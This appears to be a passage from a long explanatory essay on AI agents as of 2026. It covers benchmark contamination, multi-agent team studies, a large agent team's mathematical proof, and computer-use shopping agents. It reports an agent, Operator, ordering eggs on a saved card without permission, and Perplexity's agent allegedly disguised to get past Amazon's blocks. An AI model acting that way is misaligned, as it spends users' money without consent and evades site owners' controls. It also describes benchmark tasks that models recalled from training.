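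Another problem with the benchmark is that its bug reports and solutions are public, so models can pick them up in training. This explains how GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its chain of thought, apparently from memory of the software's release notes. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it found that all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions word for word.

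In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder tasks. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation.

A score of 80 percent is possible on a benchmark that is 30 percent broken because a broken task can be too easy as well as too hard. Some of the tests barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Since the errors can raise or lower scores, adding a few points would not correct for them.

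Even perfect tests would show only that the code works, but the programmers who maintain a project also care whether they can read it and whether it follows the project's conventions. To measure this, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 solutions by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had originally accepted, and the maintainers didn't know which solutions came from AI.

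The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human solutions, so their standards were strict or somewhat arbitrary. METR adjusted for this by treating 68 percent as a perfect score, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would get 50 percent. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded them.

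Some rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't really fix the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR did not present this as a limit on what the models could do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. The maintainers also couldn't run the tests, although METR told them the solutions had passed. METR thought better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and standards. If so, part of the gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code depends on the scaffold, and a leaderboard that uses a minimal scaffold for every model won't measure how well a product closes that gap. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar point about SWE-bench's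 leaderboard, where every model gets the same instructions.

The newest model in the study was from September 2025, so the exact proportion is out of date. The study is still the best evidence that SWE-bench scores from that period overstated how much of the work was ready to use.

### Coding agents in late 2026

DeepSWE avoids some of these faults. According to Epoch AI, its developers write the tasks from scratch and never add the solutions to public projects, which makes the solutions harder for models to learn in training. Each task has a hand-written program that checks what the software does, without requiring a particular implementation. In October, *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9 percent on the current version.

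Claude wrote or helped to write 80 percent of Anthropic's code as of May 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and OpenAI's president gave a similar figure for OpenAI in April. These figures show how widely programmers at the two companies use coding agents, but not how often an agent can finish a job alone, because a program that only completed lines a person had started could also be counted as helping to write nearly all the code.

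Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The underlying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it as a whole.

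The 88 percent figure doesn't measure how much help each change needed. It might include changes where a person typed one sentence of guidance as well as changes where a person rewrote half the code. The remaining 12 percent is still a lot of software for agents to produce without human help, and in 2021 the figure would have been zero.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so a person could still be involved in most of the changes.

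## Teams of agents

The best coding agents rely mainly on one model, so they aren't bureaucracies in the narrow sense Kokotajlo described to Collier, in which several agents divide and review the work. Such teams have had mixed results. In controlled tests, they have scored from 81 percent higher than a single agent to 70 percent lower. In September 2026, a team of about 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

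### Four ways to organise a team

Suppose an office wants the best offer from three shops for 200 USB sticks. A single agent would visit the shops one after another, while a team could send an agent to each. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of organising such a team.

In an independent team, the agents never communicate. Each writes a report, and a final step combines the reports. Kim and colleagues allowed no voting or comparison in that step, so the office might get three recommendations that contradict each other. A centralized team has an orchestrator, which hands out tasks, reads the reports and can order more work. It might notice that one shop's price excludes tax and send the agent back to check. In a decentralized team, all the agents can message each other and debate for several rounds until they agree. A hybrid team has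 an orchestrator, but the workers can also send each other some messages.

Each agent has its own context window, which holds its instructions, the results of its own commands and any messages from the others, but not the pages that the others have read. In some newer systems the orchestrator also decides how many workers it needs. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a team in which one orchestrator creates workers during the task and can give each a different role, model and set of tools.

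Agents with separate context windows can still interfere with each other. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a programming tool whose early versions gave the workers the same tools as the main agent. The workers and the main agent conflicted when they tried to update the to-do list at the same time, so the developers removed the workers' access to it.

### What a message leaves out

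Suppose one worker opens the product page from the earlier example, which lists a 32 GB stick for $11.99 and a 64 GB one for $18.99. The worker reports "sticks up to 64 GB, from $11.99". This is true, but the orchestrator may conclude that the 64 GB stick costs $11.99, and it can't discover the mistake without opening the page itself.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the general point mathematically. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M a message written from C. Then

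```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It holds because anyone who has C could write the message M themselves, throw away everything else, and do whatever the recipient would have done. A message can preserve information about the answer or lose it, but it can't add any.

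The inequality describes an ideal reader, though. Real models overlook things in long contexts, and a summary without the distractions may be more useful to them than the full text. The argument also assumes that one agent could hold everything the team has read. If three agents each read enough web pages to fill a context window, C won't fit in any single agent's context, and the choice is between three summaries that cover all the material and the full text of a third of it.

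*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on 102 questions that required combining several long documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0 out of 100 when given all the documents at once. A team with one worker per document and a coordinator scored 58.1, at 38 percent of the cost. The workers used a cheaper model and could make only five searches each, so lost context can't explain the whole gap. An ordinary search over the whole collection scored 33.0, so the team was a reasonable choice for someone who couldn't afford the full-context method.

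### Anthropic and Cognition disagree

In June 2025, two AI companies took opposite sides on whether to use teams of agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* retells the post's main example, in which one agent makes the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another makes the bird. The background might come out in the style of Super Mario and the bird might be photorealistic, so the parts wouldn't belong in the same game even though each agent did a competent job.

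The information lost in this example was a decision that neither agent reported. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) lists the two principles that Cognition proposed: agents should share their full records instead of individual messages, and developers should remember that every action carries implicit decisions, which can conflict. Sharing full records only partly helps, because agents working in parallel still can't see the choices the others are making at that moment (jxnl.co, *Why Cognition does not use multi agent systems*, 2025).

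Anthropic's Research feature used a team of agents, with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 for the workers. The workers searched the web in parallel and sent back condensed findings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, the team did 90.2 percent better than Claude Opus 4 alone in internal tests.

The team also used far more computation. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes Anthropic's figures that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* adds that token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens, although a single agent might not have been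 able to use four times as many productively before its context window filled up.

The two companies were also talking about different kinds of work. LangChain pointed out that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing, in a post summarised in Plushcap's *How and when to build multi agent systems*. Agents can read separate websites without affecting one another, but agents writing parts of one program have to agree on many details. Cognition deliberately dated its verdict, saying that "in 2025" collaborating agents produced only "fragile systems" (quoted in Floyd, *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*). By 2026 it had softened its rule to accept extra agents for research and review as long as only one agent writes, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents · How Founders Use AI* (2026).

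### The same budget for one agent or several

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave every system the same prompts, tools and total budget so that they could compare teams with single agents fairly. The budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran each model in five arrangements (a single agent and the four teams) on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. The latest version of the paper adds two benchmarks and 80 configurations, bringing the total to 260, so its figures differ from those people quote from earlier versions.

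| Benchmark | One agent's score | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on many web pages) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance-Agent (an entry-level analyst's work) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
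| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| WorkBench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the centralized team's 80.8 percent gain on Finance-Agent brought its score to 63.1 percent. Decentralized teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus and WorkBench, with gains of 9.2 and 5.6 percent. The average change across all benchmarks and arrangements was −0.3 percent.

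The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. To assess a merger, one worker in a finance team could study the news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and another the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and covered each thinly. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to do the crafting, and a third to check the inventory, even though all of them could already see it. The team spent much of its budget on discussion.

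Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 260 results to predict when a team would help. In simplified form, the part that matters most is:

```
effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P = the single agent's score,
    in standard deviations above the average
```

The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 percent. Above that, extra agents tend to do more harm than good, because there is less room for improvement and the coordination overhead remains. The finding that strong single agents gain little is better supported than this exact threshold, which is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even its sign is uncertain. A score below 45 percent doesn't guarantee a benefit, as the results on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench show.

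The full statistical model explains about 37 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to (an R² of 0.373). A simpler version with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full model is better at ranking the arrangements. It correctly predicted the best one in 87 percent of held-out configurations, though these came from the same six benchmarks.

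Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralized ones, where the orchestrator could check the workers' reports. These factors estimate from the records how much extra work the agents' errors caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. That ratio could not have been much above 2, since a single agent already failed around half the tasks.

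A fixed token budget puts large teams at a disadvantage. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralized team 28 and a hybrid team 44, so each turn in a team had to be much shorter. Kim and colleagues concluded that under such budgets, agents in teams of more than three or four have too few tokens for reasoning. This matters to anyone who pays for tokens, but it is little evidence about teams with a much larger budget.

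Tran and Kiela varied the budget. They used questions that need several facts in sequence, such as who led a country when a certain novelist was born there, and compared one agent with five kinds of team, including a debate and a chain of workers. They averaged the results of four models on two sets of questions:

| Budget in thinking tokens | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
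| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

At 100 tokens, neither approach produced useful reasoning. The single agent was ahead at 1,000 tokens, but the difference had almost disappeared at 10,000. The teams considered more possibilities but tended to drift from the question. In 23 cases where only the single agent was right, a team running on Gemini 2.5 Flash had found the correct answer but left it out of its final reply.

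The experiments also confirmed the exception to the mathematical argument. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, the chain of workers beat the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent still did better. The agents had no tools or web searches, however, so the results don't apply directly to a system like Anthropic's, whose workers bring in new information.

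### Teams that serve customers

In all six of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks, the agents work without a user. An assistant, however, has to deal with a person who may forget a detail or ask for something against the rules. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, studied this situation in about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In their team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third gave advice on company policy.

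The team scored 28 percentage points lower than a single agent on average. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. Kim and colleagues' rule predicts that a team will do better when the single agent scores below 45 percent. The single agent was clearly below that level in two of the 13 combinations, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower still. The team's worst result was with Gemini 3 Flash at the telephone company, where it scored 10.7 percent and the single agent scored 91.3 percent.

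Many conversations ended because the team ran out of tokens, even though its limit was several times what a typical single-agent conversation used. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens. The extra agents also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the records, which would have been the best reason to use them.

However, a serious flaw in the team was that the orchestrator couldn't see the second agent's list of tools. It often ordered actions that didn't exist or left out necessary details, and the second agent carried out only 25 percent of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi later showed the orchestrator the list in a small trial, and the second agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written, but they didn't repeat the full experiment. Their result is strong evidence that a plausible team can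 be much worse than one agent, but weaker evidence about what a well-designed team could do.

### A catalogue of failures

Teams can fail in many ways besides having an uninformed manager. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known catalogue of these failures, called MAST, which *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) summarizes. The catalogue covers more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks. Cemri and colleagues developed its categories from 150 of those records with the help of experts, whose agreement was high (a κ of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

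The catalogue has 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines. The USB order could go wrong in each of these ways:

- System design: a worker ignores the 64 GB requirement, or nothing tells the team when to stop searching.
- Misalignment between agents: one worker finds that a shop has only 50 sticks in stock, but doesn't mention it or gets no attention.
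- Task verification: nobody compares the final order with the original request, or somebody does and misses the error.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports shares of 42, 37 and 21 percent for these groups, from an early version with about 200 records. *Maat* (2026) notes that the latest revision gives different percentages. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that the same research found popular frameworks failed up to 86.7 percent of the time.

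These numbers can't show that teams are worse than single agents, because a single agent can also ignore a requirement or fail to check its work. Only misalignment between agents is specific to teams. Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, since an organisation of capable people can still fail if it is badly structured. That seems right for failures caused by hidden information, but a better model should ignore fewer instructions.

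Asking agents to criticise one another can also backfire. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which the majority's criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, a pipeline produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Review still seems more useful than management in at least one kind of work, editing spreadsheets. *SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) added a manager and a reviewer to a spreadsheet agent. The manager raised accuracy by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance, and the reviewer raised it by 4.5. Together they reduced the share of tasks with silently wrong results from 33 to 25 percent. Limiting the agent to basic cell operations lowered accuracy by 47 points, so good tools mattered far more than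 the manager or the reviewer.

Some developers now build the review into the code. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system with up to 16 workers, an agent that finishes its task becomes a reviewer of the others' work. The orchestrator has no tool for sending the final report until the review is over. This mandatory review resembles an office procedure more closely than almost anything else in the recent literature.

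### Training the orchestrator

In most of these experiments, a person wrote the orchestrator's instructions for how to manage. Kokotajlo predicted that whole bureaucracies would be trained with reinforcement learning. The closest public example is Kimi K2.5, whose orchestrator was trained this way by the Chinese company Moonshot. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, found no other commercial system whose developer had openly described doing so.

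Moonshot calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The orchestrator can create a worker as an action, just as it can run a search. The survey reports up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6.

As in DeepSeek's training, the model can learn from many attempts at the same task. In some attempts at the USB order, the orchestrator might visit all three shops itself and run out of space. In others, it might create a worker for each shop with clear instructions, or create 30 workers that mostly repeat one another's work. Over many tasks, the model can learn when to delegate and what to tell its workers.

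An agent rewarded only for correct orders has little reason to save time. If visits to three shops take 10, 12 and 15 minutes, one agent needs 37 minutes, while three workers in parallel need 15 plus the time to combine their reports. A developer who wants faster answers could include elapsed time in the reward.

In a team of agents, it's harder to tell which agent caused a result. If the orchestrator gives good instructions but a worker misreads a price, the order fails and training discourages the good instructions along with the mistake. A developer can train only the orchestrator and keep the workers fixed, which makes the cause easier to identify, but then the workers don't improve. Training all the agents together could improve the orchestrator and the workers, but each agent would have to adapt to others that were changing too.

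The public evidence about Kimi K2.5 covers only the training of the orchestrator, and Kokotajlo predicted more than that. Anthropic's documentation shows that Claude Code can create workers, but the survey found nothing there about whether Anthropic trained the model to manage them.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Published experiments rarely go beyond a few dozen agents. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested software teams of 1 to 32 agents with job titles such as product manager and system architect. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of around eight, though that isn't necessarily the size that produced the best software. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size.

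On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a team of agents about 300 times larger than the biggest of these had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down. The agents proved that it can by constructing an example in which a fluid starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

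OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the company organised its agents. On 1 September it set agents running on an unreleased model, much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. It divided the agents into groups. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it.

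A group of nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach. They moved agents from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to other groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

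The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI's executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is about 48,000 output tokens per message. If 10,000 agents had run the whole time, each would have sent about three messages an hour. The agents evidently did most of their thinking alone, unlike the small teams in Kim and colleagues' study, which used much of a tiny budget to communicate.

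OpenAI hasn't said whether the winning group had an orchestrator, how the agents divided the problem, or which agents could message each other. People made some of the most important management decisions, such as which problem to concentrate on and when to share ideas between groups. The idea that the problem was solvable came partly from rumours OpenAI heard before it began, which turned out to be about work by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Credit for the result is in dispute. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they published it.

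### Why mathematics suits a large team

A search for a proof needs only one success. If a single attempt has a chance p of finding the right approach, then n independent attempts have this chance of finding it at least once:

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Agents that run on the same model tend to have the same ideas, so their attempts are far from independent. This is presumably why OpenAI encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. An office can't buy USB sticks this way, because it can't place 10,000 orders and keep only the best one.

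Mathematical results also lose less than most information does when condensed into messages. If one agent proves that a term in an equation stays small, the others can use that result without knowing about the fifty failed attempts, and can check the proof if they doubt it. A worker's summary of a product page comes with no such proof, so anyone who doubts it has to go back to the page.

The Lean check let people trust a long proof that no person had followed from beginning to end. But it came after the 88 hours, so it can't explain how the agents avoided misleading one another while they worked. OpenAI's account doesn't cover this, but the agents may have checked each other's arguments as mathematicians do, or run calculations to test them.

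None of this contradicts Kim and colleagues' findings. A single agent's chance of solving Navier–Stokes in one attempt was presumably far below 45 percent, and agents could explore different approaches separately. The budget was about 27 million times larger than the average in their study. A company can justify such a budget for a famous problem, but for most errands, the agents have to cost less than what the user wants to buy.

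The result doesn't show how much organising the agents contributed. OpenAI used a much stronger model than the public had, and switched to a better-trained version of it during the project. It has not published a comparison in which one agent, or 10,000 agents that never communicated, got the same 130 billion tokens. The Euler result suggests that 100 agents with this model could already do remarkable mathematics, so the other 9,900 may have contributed less than one would expect from the size of the group.

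## The forecast's two test errands: shopping online and building a website

In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that people in 2022 would dream of agents that could buy a USB stick online or build a professor's website. Agents became able to build websites before they could shop online. Buying a USB stick is far easier than solving the Navier–Stokes problem, but it requires an agent to use another company's website and spend the user's money. A professor's website consists mostly of files that an agent can write by itself and the professor can check before anyone else sees them.

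### How an agent works a screen

Most online shops sell through web pages that people read and click. A computer-use agent uses the same pages through the screen. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model chooses an action, such as a click at particular coordinates. The scaffold carries out the action with the computer's mouse or keyboard, then takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats.

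Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, used a loop of this kind to test models on 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs and websites. The model writes each action as a line of Python. On the product page from the earlier example, where the shop preselects the 32 GB stick, part of a run might look like this:

```
what the screenshot shows          what the model writes
shop's home page                   click(640, 80)
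cursor in the search box           write('USB stick 64GB')
search text typed                  press('enter')
list of results                    click(412, 530)
product page, 32 GB selected       click(905, 466)   # 64 GB button
product page, price now $18.99     hotkey('alt', 'left')   # go back
```

The model can also output a signal to wait, to mark the task as finished or to mark it as impossible. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task and put only the three most recent screenshots and actions in the prompt. Under those rules, the first price would probably have dropped out of the prompt before an agent comparing three shops reached the third.

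The scaffold can send the model the accessibility tree instead of a screenshot. This is a list of the buttons, fields and text on the screen that operating systems provide for screen-reading software. The tree gives each button's name and exact position, so the model doesn't have to work out from an image where to click. In 2024, GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent of the tasks with the tree, the best result of any model, while no model completed more than 5.8 percent from screenshots alone. But a raw tree can run to millions of tokens, and some programs don't supply a usable one. Xie and colleagues expected screenshots to work better in the long run, and they seem to have been right. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86 percent of a revised version of the tasks without the tree, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

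### Buying through a direct connection

A chatbot can also exchange data directly with the shop's computers instead of using the web page. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a standard for this, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. The chatbot sends the shop a product number, a quantity and an address, and the shop replies with the total, including tax and delivery. If the user approves, the chatbot passes on a payment code that works only at that shop and only up to an agreed amount.

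This prevents some of the smart buyer's mistakes. The 32 GB and 64 GB sticks can have separate product numbers and prices, so there is no preselected button to overlook, and ordinary code can compare the shop's figures with the user's limit. The model could still pick a bad stick. The main drawback is that the shop has to build its side of the connection. An agent that uses the screen can in principle buy from any shop, including one that doesn't want agents using its site.

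### Three products and a benchmark

Anthropic released the first computer-use agent from a major AI company on 22 October 2024, as a test version for developers. The company warned that it was slow and made frequent errors. While Anthropic was recording one demonstration, Claude stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. This was a literal example of Kokotajlo's prediction that the models of 2024 would get "distracted".

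OpenAI followed with Operator on 23 January 2025, for American subscribers who paid $200 a month. It ran a browser on OpenAI's computers, handed control to the user for passwords and card numbers, and was supposed to ask before placing an order. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, combined Operator's browser with deep research and a command line, and was also available to subscribers who paid $20 a month. OpenAI closed Operator at the end of August.

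*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, notes that an animation in OpenAI's announcement showed ChatGPT agent booking a trip on Expedia, and that such agents had struggled to find many users. The group counted this as a success for *AI 2027*, which had predicted both the advertisements and the weak demand. The weak demand reflects less well on the 2021 essay, which predicted that assistants would catch on about a year later.

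OSWorld scores rose quickly over the same period:

| Date | Model or product | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with the accessibility tree | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | Operator | 38.1% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86% |
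| For comparison | Human testers in 2024 | 72.4% |

Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists the scores from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.4. Those scores and the Fable 5 score come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, released it in July 2025 after addressing more than 300 problems in the original.

Models therefore passed the human score in early 2026, but that score was a low standard. The testers were computer science students who hadn't used the programs before, and they attempted the tasks before the faults in them were corrected. Experienced users would presumably do better on the corrected set.

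Most OSWorld tasks take fewer than ten actions, according to an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues that Epoch AI cites. A typical task is to fill an image's background with green. Epoch AI examined every task in a later version of the benchmark and found that about 15 percent need only a command line. It also found that in another 30 percent, the model can replace much of the clicking with short programs. A higher score may therefore reflect better Python programming, which wouldn't help a model buy something from an online shop. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10 percent of the tasks.

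Some OSWorld tasks resemble shopping. One is to find the cheapest New York hotel for two adults next weekend. Its automatic checker relies on the exact structure of TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign could make the task impossible to pass. Another is to list hire cars at Boston airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. Its checker also requires a pick-up time of noon, which the request doesn't mention. Both tasks end once the results are on the screen, before anyone pays.

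### Errands that take an hour

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a much harder test from the same benchmark team, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expenses claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an inbox and charges in a bank account, and gets the employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is played by another model.

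Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, but it completed 20.6 percent of the new tasks, and each attempt cost about $72. It usually completed part of a task, earning 54.8 percent of the available credit on average. The agents in the study were generally competent at clicking and coding, but they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from and repairing errors.

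Newer models do better. Steel.dev's *osworld 2*, a table of published results, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as completing 32 percent of tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7 percent, though Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run. Many companies prefer to advertise scores that include partial credit, and by that measure Fable 5.1 scored 77.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 72.6 percent. The completion rate is more informative for an errand, because an order for the right stick with the wrong delivery address would earn most of the partial credit.

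Most shopping is simpler than these tasks, so an agent that scores 32 percent might succeed in buying a USB stick more often than that. But the benchmark leaves out two of the hardest parts of a purchase, which are getting past the blocks that real sites use against bots and entering personal details. The researchers run their own copies of email, banking and booking sites, partly to avoid those blocks. A hotel task listed by Steel.dev has the agent choose a suite at Le Meurice in Paris, then stop before entering personal details.

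### Thirty-one dollars for a dozen eggs

ChatGPT could do part of the shopping errand from March 2023, when OpenAI added plugins. With Instacart's plugin, it could plan a meal and fill a basket with the ingredients, but the user followed a link to pay. In 2024 the start-up Rabbit sold a $199 device that was meant to order food through DoorDash, but reviewers found it unreliable. That November, the search company Perplexity let subscribers in the United States buy products from some shops without leaving its chatbot.

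Operator was the first widely publicised product that could attempt a purchase at almost any shop. When OpenAI tested an early version without safeguards on about 100 typical requests, the agent made 13 errors. Five were serious or hard to undo, including an order for the wrong food. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation, and in a separate test it did so before 92 percent of risky actions.

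In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery, but did not tell it to buy any. Operator went to Instacart, where he had a saved card, and ordered a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, fees and a tip. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

Operator successfully found the product, got through the checkout and paid, but it lacked permission to buy and apparently didn't apply the word "cheap" to the total. A fixed spending limit in the surrounding code would have blocked the order, but only if Fowler had thought to set one for a request that wasn't supposed to cost anything.

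### Checkout inside the chatbot

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. It let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT through a direct connection, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Google and Microsoft announced similar systems in January 2026.

Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, and one of its executives told *Wired* in March 2026 that people bought these at a third of the rate of products they had to click through to Walmart's own site to buy. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two groups of products may have differed. In the same month, OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, leaving payment to the shops' own checkouts and concentrating on helping people find products.

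Many people now leave the searching and comparing to a chatbot and place the order themselves. Adobe, which tracks visits to American retail sites, counted nearly eight times as many arrivals from AI services in the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier.

### Shops that refuse

Some shops don't want agents using their sites. Amazon blocked many AI companies' programs from its site during 2025. In November it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser could log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon said that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's rights. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' Amazon accounts, and an appeals court put the order on hold about a week later.

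Other companies object mainly to unsupervised buying. In July 2025 Shopify added a notice to its merchants' sites forbidding automated purchases without a final review step. In early 2026 eBay changed its terms to ban agents that place orders without human review.

Amazon has a commercial reason to resist outside shopping agents. It earns more than $50 billion a year from advertising, much of it from sellers who pay for a better place in the search results, and paid placement would do little to influence an agent that reads 40 listings and picks the best. Amazon does use such agents itself. The Buy for Me feature in its app uses an agent to order from other companies' sites, and in January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them.

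### Did the purchase work by 2024?

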